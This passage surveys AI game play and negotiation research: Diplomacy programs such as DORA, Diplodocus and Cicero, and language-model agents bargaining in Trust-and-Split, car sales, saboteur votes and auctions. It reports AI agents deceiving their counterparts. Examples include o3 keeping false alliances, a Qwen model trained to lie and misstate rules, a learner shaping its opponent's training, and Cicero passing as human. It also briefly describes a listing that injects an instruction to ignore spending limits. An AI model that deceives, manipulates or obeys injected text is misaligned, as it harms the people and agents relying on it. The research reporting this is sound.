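AlphaStar's high rank among human players is evidence of strong play, but it doesn't show how AlphaStar would do against a program trained for weeks to find its remaining weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test of similar training methods in another two-player game. Programs trained in a league, or with the related method that Lanctot and colleagues proposed, were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. But when researchers froze each program and trained a new opponent against it, the new opponent eventually won more than half of its games in every case.

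## Diplomacy programs among human players

The Go adversary gained only when KataGo lost. In the board game Diplomacy, some players would gain from working with a program, but the program can still do badly because they expect it to make different moves.

Seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them "supply centres", and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Every turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. A unit has a strength of one, plus one for each unit that supports it, and equal strengths usually produce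 a standoff in which nobody moves, so players who work alone make little progress.

In the full game, players talk privately in pairs before they write their orders. They can promise anything, but no agreement is binding (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked.

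Most games end without an outright winner. A common scoring rule then divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player holds. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, they score 40, 25.6, 14.4, 10 and 10 percent. The scores of all seven players always add up to 100 percent, so the average is 14.3 percent.

### Conventions that clash

Suppose France and Germany each have one unit next to a region that an English unit occupies. Both would benefit from driving England out, whichever of them takes the region.

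| | Germany attacks | Germany supports France |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | Standoff | France takes the region |
| France supports Germany | Germany takes the region | Nothing happens |

France attacking with German support is an equilibrium, and so is Germany attacking with French support. Self-play can settle on either. If a French player who learned the first convention meets a German player who learned the second, both attack and both attacks fail. If the French player learned the second and the German player the first, both offer support and neither attacks.

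The equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply to seven-player Diplomacy. The game is still zero-sum in total, but two players can gain together at a third's expense, so they need to agree on how to do it.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned no-press Diplomacy without using any human games. On each turn, one neural network suggests orders for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the suggested orders, and training moves both networks towards the result. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA also tries small changes to promising ones to find better options missing from the network's suggestions.

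In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA was superhuman. It played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, the harder side to play. Its overall average, adjusted to reduce the effect of luck, was 78 percent. Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5 percent of the time.

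The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested one DORA among six copies of another program, and one copy of another program among six DORAs. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot improves on human-like play by looking one turn ahead, and it scored 26.6 percent against people online, according to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020).

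| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Clashing conventions explain these scores better than a difference in skill does. DORA scored 11.0 percent among SearchBots, only a little below average. If that was because SearchBot was the slightly stronger player, SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs, but it scored almost nothing. The two training runs are even better evidence of clashing conventions, because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

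When an outsider and its potential ally fail to coordinate, the points they miss go to the other players, because the total score is fixed. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

### A penalty for departing from human play

An obvious remedy is to start self-play from networks trained on human games. One such program scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots, but only when the researchers stopped its training early and never updated the network that suggested orders during its training games. Without such restrictions, self-play gradually moves a program away from the human conventions it started with.

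Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which keeps human play as a fixed reference point. It assumes that each player i tries to maximise

U = u(π, others) − λ × D( π ‖ τ ).

Here π gives the player's probability of choosing each possible set of orders, and u is the expected reward given what the others do. The "anchor" τ gives the probabilities predicted by a network that imitates people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the anchor, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For fixed behaviour by the others, the best choice gives each set of orders a a probability proportional to

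τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ ),

where Q(a) is the expected reward from a.

Suppose people choose plan A 90 percent of the time and plan B 10 percent of the time, although B would raise the player's expected score by 10 percentage points. The formula gives these probabilities of choosing B:

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |
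| 0 | 100% |

When λ is zero, there is no penalty and the player takes the better plan, as DORA would. A very large λ makes the player copy people, including their mistakes.

The method applies the same formula to every player, so it also predicts what the other players will do. In Diplomacy, these predictions are at least as accurate as those of a network that only imitates people. Such a network overestimates how often people make serious blunders, and the reward term corrects for this.

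Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their version, DiL-piKL, replaces the single λ with a range of values to allow for some players who stick closely to human habits and others who mostly pursue reward. They used it during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus.

Diplodocus predicts other players using values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. For its own moves, it uses 0.0001 on every turn but the first, which leaves it almost free to choose the most rewarding orders. It can still cooperate with people because it estimates rewards assuming that its neighbours are human-like. An attack that depends on support no human would give has a low expected reward, however well it might work among copies of the program.

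### Diplodocus in a human tournament

The researchers tested Diplodocus and two other programs in 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. The table shows selected results for the 43 participants who played at least five games. They are ranked by Elo rating, which here adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and for the power the player was assigned.

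| Participant | Elo rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different penalty weights. Their training otherwise closely followed DORA's, so the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA, nearly three times its standard error, is good evidence that the penalty worked. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

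BRBot learned the best response to a network that imitates people, with no allowance for players who depart from that model. In games with people, its score was too close to Diplodocus's to tell which program was better. In a larger test against a mix of programs, BRBot scored 18 percent, while the two Diplodocus versions scored 28 and 29 percent.

Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, for example, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how they would turn against it. But the second expert also saw avoidable blunders when DORA was playing alone, so ordinary bad play explains part of its result.

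All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, though one of them considered Diplodocus-Low very weak. Even Diplodocus-High sometimes kept proposing an alliance to a neighbour who had refused, or tried to side with a player who was attacking it. A good model of how people usually play can still mispredict a particular neighbour.

### Cicero reads the messages

Diplodocus played without messages. Meta added messaging in a program called Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The researchers had records of over 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages.

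To predict another player's orders, Cicero starts with a network that has learned what people do after a given conversation on a given board. The piKL algorithm then uses this prediction as an anchor and shifts it towards orders that would benefit the player. A promise therefore raises the predicted probability of the promised move, but by less if the player would gain from breaking the promise. Cicero has no separate step for judging whether a message is a lie.

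In one position, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees and asks France to pull back a fleet, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw too, and pulls back the fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 percent chance of an attack and prepares for one. If England agrees only if France leaves two of its own regions open, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies in place.

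Cicero can't see conversations between other players. It predicts each player's moves from its own messages with that player, then adjusts the combined prediction to allow for plans others may have made together.

For its own orders, it chooses the a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ × ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

On a 0-to-1 scale, a plan that people would choose a tenth as often as another has to score about 0.007 (0.003 × ln 10) higher. Even a modest gain can therefore lead Cicero to depart from human habits.

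A language model then writes messages that fit the orders Cicero plans for itself and the orders it is trying to get from the recipient. Filters remove most nonsense, as well as messages that would reveal too much. Cicero recalculates its plans whenever it sends or receives a message, so its messages mostly match its plans at the time, though those plans can change later.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Players had five minutes per turn to negotiate, which left little time to investigate an odd message. The researchers suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero pass as human.

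### Why the opponents were not told

The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but until the study was over, nobody told Cicero's opponents that a program was in their game. Brown and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about a program to look for it and treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

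Such an attack can make sense even for a player with nothing against programs. At the start of a game, the seven powers are fairly evenly matched and several players need a shared target, so "attack the program" is an easy plan to agree on. In the Diplodocus tournament, people knew that each game included one program, but all the players were anonymous.

Secrecy also kept Cicero's opponents playing much like the people in its training data, who had mostly played other people. Players who have agreed to eliminate the program behave differently, and Cicero's anchor might predict their moves badly. The 2022 results therefore show how well Cicero did among people who treated it as human.

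### How much did Cicero's words contribute?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, told players in advance that they would face a program. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Players had ten minutes per turn and recorded their planned moves before negotiating. They also marked the lies in their own messages and the suspected lies in messages they received.

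Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so picking winners at random would have given it about 14 wins. The copies may also have cooperated more easily with one another. Better evidence of its strength is that, for each of the seven powers, Cicero ended with more centres on average than people did. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0.

The human players became fairly good at spotting Cicero by the end of a game, especially if they had played it before. They also lied to it more often. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7 and 0.6 percent of all the messages people sent, which exaggerates the difference because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another. People marked about 5.3 percent of their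 messages to Cicero as lies, and 2.0 percent of their messages to one another.

They also trusted Cicero less, suspecting 14.4 percent of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people. Yet automatic checks found that Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. The checks are unreliable because only about half of the broken commitments they flagged were real, but they provide no evidence that the extra suspicion was justified.

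When Cicero suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent when another person made the suggestion. Cicero's arguments may have been worse, or people may have discounted them because they suspected they came from a program. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group of players who didn't know about Cicero.

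In another experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained an estimated 0.2 centres over sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. The researchers infer that Cicero wins mainly through tactics.

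That inference is less secure for games with people. Copies of the same program already have similar expectations about who will attack and who will support, but a person and a program may not, so they may need messages much more. Still, SearchBot and Diplodocus scored about as well among people in no-press games as Cicero did with messages. The formats and opponents differed, but the results suggest that good tactics and human-like expectations can achieve such scores without persuasive language.

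### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a large collection of human Diplomacy games for training. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether general-purpose language models can play without such training, but they have mostly tested them against other programs.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play the full game. In their main comparison, the tested model always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model, controlled the other six powers. Larger models generally scored higher over 20 games each. Between 6 and 14 percent of orders were invalid, so some failures came from trouble with the rules rather than misjudging other players.

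Other tests also use narrow groups of opponents. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) first places one model among six neutral agents with messages turned off, then divides the powers among two to five agents. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model for no-press games and tests it alone against six copies of another program. The programs used as opponents include a version of Cicero. These experiments can compare how well models play in a particular setting, but they include no people.

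Games between different leading models produced more varied behaviour. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the best performers in a series Duffy organised learned to lie and betray. Xataka On reports that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray others even when this guaranteed defeat. An ally that knew Claude would never betray it could leave their shared border undefended and send its units elsewhere.

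It is unclear whether o3's methods would work on people. Human players hold grudges and may stop dealing with someone they have caught lying. But they are not good at catching lies. In the games Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people detected only five of the 45 lies they told one another.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes language-model agents as largely untested in games where players cooperate for a while to win later. It introduces a conquest game with private negotiations and secret objectives to help fill this gap. DORA's results show that tests against a single kind of opponent can't fill it. DORA averaged 22.8 percent among six DipNets but 2.2 percent among six copies of the program that started from human play and continued with self-play.

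## Language-model agents that bargain, buy and sell

General-purpose language models also haggle over ordinary goods. In December 2025, about seventy people at the AI company Anthropic let copies of its model Claude bargain for them in a market called Project Deal. Each person told an agent what to buy or sell, what prices were acceptable and how to negotiate, then took no further part in the bargaining. Within a week the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants met to exchange the goods. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal as background to its own experiments.

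The gaps in a language-model agent's model class are harder to identify than those of a poker program with a list of bets, because the language model was trained on text about liars, cheats and eccentric hagglers and can write sensibly about almost any kind of counterpart. An outsider has to infer the gaps from behaviour, such as repeated losses to the same trick or offers that stay the same after clear evidence about the other side. The agent's written reasoning helps, but an agent can describe a counterpart correctly and still bargain badly against it.

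### Odd bargaining and smuggled instructions

Suppose an agent may spend up to $100 on a used bicycle. If it believes a seller's false claim that another buyer has offered $95, it has misjudged a counterpart. The error is different if another seller's listing tells AI agents to ignore their spending limits and pay $150, and the agent obeys. It has then mistaken a seller's text for an order from its owner, through an attack called prompt injection.

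*SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lists prompt injection separately from strategic manipulation by other agents. Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary bug, because it can work on an agent that understands sellers well. The two also need different protections. A payment system that refuses anything over $100 would block a $150 payment triggered by prompt injection, but it would not stop the agent from paying $96 to beat a rival offer that doesn't exist.

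*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Schneider and colleagues in which people easily exploited language models through persistence, which is a bargaining tactic, and adversarial prompting, which can include smuggled instructions. This evidence mixes the two, but the experiments that follow are about bargaining.

### A small model that learned to lie

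Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a small model to exploit a much larger one in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players' hands and requests become public before the next round.

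The players earn the most together if they report their hands truthfully and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. The table shows the average points per round, calculated from the rules by assuming each player has the winning hand half the time.

| Player A | Player B | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 50 | 50 |
| Always asks for everything | Always asks for everything | 27.5 | 27.5 |
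| Always asks for everything | Cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
| Also lies about losing hands | Believes the lies and cooperates | 55 | 0 |

The liar earns only 5 points more per round than it would by cooperating, while its victim loses 50.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times as large. They set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort and never updated it, and they rewarded Qwen only for its own points. Qwen played poorly at first, began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, and kept widening the gap. A similar attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, took about 150 steps, though the researchers ran it only once.

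The learner sometimes won by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a conversation that Piche and colleagues reproduce, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic but did not consider whether the other player might be deceiving it.

GPT-OSS-120B could almost certainly have explained the rules of rock-paper-scissors and what a lie is, so it could probably represent a lying opponent. But it played as if its opponent could not lie, and it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model cannot represent a possibility or does not consider it. Generally poor play explains only part of the result, because the model's score fell as the learner improved.

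Low reasoning effort may also have contributed to the result, so it is weak evidence about newer models that reason for longer. Newer models catch some false claims. In one conversation from Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 claimed that no trade could benefit both sides, and a Gemini model from Google disputed this and secured the best trade available. But GPT-5.1 had not been trained to fool that Gemini model, as Qwen had been to fool GPT-OSS-120B.

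Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to earn points for themselves while playing against copies of themselves. All the models became greedy, both in Trust-and-Split and in two simpler games.

### An agent that retaliates

The researchers then tried a training method called Advantage Alignment, which also takes the counterpart's results into account. Apart from a discount factor close to one, it gives each action the credit

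A + β × B × S.

A is how much better or worse than usual the agent does after the action, and B is the same measure for its counterpart. S is the sum of A over earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. The constant β sets how much the counterpart's results matter, and was 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Suppose an agent gives up coins, losing 1 unit while its counterpart gains 4. If the agent has recently done well, with S at 0.5, the credit is −1 + 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 3, and training encourages giving. If S is −0.5, the credit is −5 and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help counterparts that have treated it well and to stop helping those that haven't.

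Piche and colleagues tested these retaliating agents against agents they had trained to be greedy or cooperative. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's average | Counterpart's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Retaliating | Retaliating | 41.6 | 41.6 |
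| Retaliating | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Retaliating | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent does very well against a cooperative one but gains little from one that retaliates. A new learner trained against a frozen retaliating agent learned to cooperate, because exploiting that agent brought little gain. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, did not produce robust cooperation in this game.

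The method is unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings ended in garbled text. The new learner also used only one kind of training. A different attacker might still exploit these agents, since Go programs that resisted one attack often lost to the next.

### Steering how a counterpart learns

GPT-OSS-120B stayed fixed while its opponent trained. When a counterpart is still learning, an agent can exploit it in another way, by choosing actions partly to influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested it with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model.

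The copies played simple two-choice games in blocks of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner saw only the result of the last round and updated itself after each block to earn more points. The shaper also saw a running count of all earlier results, and it updated itself only after five blocks, based on its total points. So it could learn that giving up points in one block would earn it more later, once the other player had changed.

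In the table, each pair of payoffs gives the row player's points first. The last two columns show average points per round after training.

| Game | Payoffs | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate 3, 3; both defect 1, 1; defect against cooperate 4, 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | Same side 1, −1; different sides −1, 1 | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
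| Chicken | Both swerve 2, 2; both go straight −5, −5; straight against swerve 3, 1 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag 4, 4; both hunt hare 1, 1; hare against stag 3, 0 | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 point per round, but the shaper's opponent averaged only 0.10 because it had learned to keep cooperating with a player that almost always defected. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally withdrew it gradually. The opponent treated the shaper as a fixed part of the environment, so it could not represent a partner that cooperated in order to train it.

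In matching pennies, the shaper got almost the same result as the opponent in the earlier coin example, although that opponent already knew the learner's rule and the shaper had to discover from play how to predict its opponent. Both sides of the coin came up about equally often, so the shaper's opponent had not got stuck on heads or tails.

The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. When an ordinary learner received a count of all results in the current block, its scores in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies hardly changed. In chicken, this learner usually won, but it lost every time when the researchers changed the letters its opponent used for the two moves. The letters changed how the opponent tended to play at the start, which determined who gave way.

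Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, ordinary learners usually settled for hares because hunting stag alone earns nothing, but the shaper led its partner to hunt stag with it, which earns both players more.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one small model, which chose single letters and could not talk to its opponent. They leave open whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. If an assistant's weights stay fixed during a negotiation, a shaper has no training updates to steer, but it could still influence later versions if the developer trains them on records of those negotiations.

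### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent might lose to a counterpart because it doesn't understand the counterpart, or because it does but doesn't act on that understanding. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, separated these causes in simulated car sales. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms, including price, colour, delivery and warranty. Each copy had private weights for how much it valued each term. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

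The table shows results from 100 negotiations per condition. A score of 0 means the deal was no better for the agent than walking away, and a score of 1 means it was the agent's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

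When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069, more than three times the standard error. The seller lost 0.044, which could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

The agents had understood the information. In their written reasoning, they identified the other side's top priorities early and mostly correctly, and the accuracy of informed buyers passed 70 percent by the middle of the negotiation. If a seller doesn't care about colour and knows that the buyer badly wants a red car, it should offer red in return for a higher price. But the sellers tended to agree to red without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers that gave in on the model or the interior received essentially the same price as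 those that didn't. The final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

The buyers ran on the same model as the sellers and tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted, so training that makes assistants helpful may not explain the sellers' behavior. The model may have been imitating how salespeople treat customers, but the experiment didn't test this.

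Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a template that required the agent to state, before each offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could write a reasonable exchange for one turn but did not follow through on it in later turns. The researchers repeated their experiments with another model, DeepSeek-R1, but did not test the leading models of late 2026.

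### Recognising a saboteur

The car buyers and sellers had no wish to harm each other, but Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) included a hostile agent in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five agents, representing groups such as a delivery company and a couriers' guild, try to agree on five issues. One of them only pretends to negotiate and has secret instructions to prevent any agreement. The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, and the others vote on it. A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's.

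Each game offers at least one deal that meets the minimum demands of all four honest agents, so they can outvote the saboteur. But if the saboteur rejects a deal, one honest rejection is enough to block it. The same five agents play 20 games in a row. After each game, the honest agents give every other agent a trust score, and they carry only these scores into the next game.

The main tests used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast, with either one or two honest agents told to bargain hard. By the fifth game in the version with two hard bargainers, honest agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 percent or more of assessments. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement when agents chose their own criteria for trust. The two versions gave the agents different private preferences, so each column is best read separately.

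| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 47.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 47.0% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| The same advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |

Trust scores significantly raised agreement only when the agents also received advice on how to use them, and the advice was not enough without informative scores. In a further test, Grok received the advice along with scores it had formed earlier without the advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had calculated trust. The earlier scores therefore already contained enough information about the hard bargainer to improve agreement.

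The agents changed their offers once they recognised the saboteur. Without trust scores, at most 13 percent of the proposals the researchers classified were designed to pass without a distrusted agent's vote. The share was 19 to 37 percent with scores and 41 to 52 percent with scores and advice. Agents were also more willing to accept proposals from agents they trusted.

The agents usually missed what the saboteur's behaviour meant for their own votes. In the version with two hard bargainers, Gemini's failed games typically included a deal that met every honest agent's minimum demands but lost because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. That hard bargainer usually knew whom to distrust, but it worked out that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive in only 0.8 percent of such cases. Some agents concluded instead that the deal would fail however they voted.

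Part of this stubbornness comes from the experiment's instructions, which told hard bargainers to hold out for more than their minimum. The instructions can't explain all of it, because the advice reduced Grok's rejections even though the instructions stayed the same.

The problem was much smaller in two other models. With two hard bargainers and no trust scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 percent of games and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini in 95.5 percent. GPT-5.4-Mini sometimes reached agreement by accepting less than its minimum, which DeepSeek almost never did. DeepSeek may have recognised that its vote mattered, or it may have been quicker to compromise.

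### Auctions that fail when everyone knows everything

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including several of the newest available in November 2026, in a market with three buyers who each want one item and three sellers who each have one. All six name a single price at the same time. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades halfway between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is too low.

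In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by the value they placed on an item and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they knew the exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain from trade they achieved.

| Model | Order only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
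| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $75 and the seller might ask for $45, and they trade at $60. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $70 because the buyer would still gain, while the buyer might bid $50 because the seller would still make a profit. They then don't trade, and miss a possible combined gain of $40.

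This looks like hard bargaining rather than freezing. When given exact figures, sellers of all ten models asked for higher markups over their costs, and buyers of nine models bid further below their values. An agent that was cautious because it lacked information should have become more willing to trade when it received some. The missed trades were also concentrated in markets with wide margins, where there was the most to bargain over. Nine models completed fewer trades in those markets, while several completed more where margins were narrow. Some individual prices were extreme enough to amount to a refusal to trade, so the averages can't rule out freezing in every case.

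As a result, the two agents miscoordinate. In the example, any price from $40 to $80 is an equilibrium if both sides name it, and knowing each other's figures does not settle which price to choose. Each agent had accurate information about its counterpart's finances but predicted its bid poorly. Pairing copies of the same model did not solve this, because the copy that sells aims high and the copy that buys aims low. Erdogan and colleagues also paired Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with one another, and exact figures reduced the gains in all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

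Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lost about a third of their gains, while the older GPT-5.1 lost much less. Agents were not always harmed by knowing each other's exact values. This knowledge improved the results of nine models when two agents traded ten kinds of goods, which made good exchanges hard to find.

Conversation also helped some models. In another test, a buyer and a seller who knew each other's figures took turns making offers. Each agreement received a score from 0 to 1, where an equal split of the gains scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7's agreements stayed lopsided. With six messages, its sellers took 98.7 percent of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4 percent when they spoke second. The agent that spoke first also made the last offer, which the other could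 only accept or reject. Accepting a tiny share is better than getting nothing, but an agent that always accepts one gives its counterpart a reason to wait for the deadline. GPT-5.1 used its last possible offer in 57 percent of negotiations when it knew the exact figures and in 17 percent when it knew only that a deal was possible.

A mediator can use the figures without giving either side a reason to demand more. Erdogan and colleagues found that a mediator with full information came close to the best possible trades. Yang and Nyarko tested a similar idea with people who had already agreed on the sale of a web domain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the two sides separately and suggested a better deal, which 87 percent of pairs accepted. The suggestions mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price.

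### Shops, book swaps and larger tests

Language models have begun to buy and sell outside bargaining games. Erdogan and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model managed a small shop, and Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market of customer and business agents. A model running a shop has to deal with people, who may keep asking for a discount after being refused. Yang and Nyarko cite 2026 work by Qian and colleagues in which models bargaining with people conceded trades that a human would have held out on. Those models behaved more like the accommodating sellers in the car experiment than the stubborn bidders in the auctions, so a model's toughness seems to depend on the situation as well as the counterpart.

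Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. To test how well the agents predicted their owners' preferences, Anthropic had each person and their agent rank the same ten books. The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

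According to Anthropic, the Claude agents in the book swap traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. But their counterparts were other Claude agents working for colleagues who wanted everyone to get a good book, so the swap was a mild test of how Claude handles strangers. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

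Larger simulations also suggest that the choice of model matters. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer with private information about demand, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, and more capable models created more value. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a study of which of five leading models comes out ahead and why, but gives neither the models' names nor the winner. Creating more value in a negotiation is different from resisting a counterpart trained to exploit the agent, as Qwen was in Trust-and-Split.

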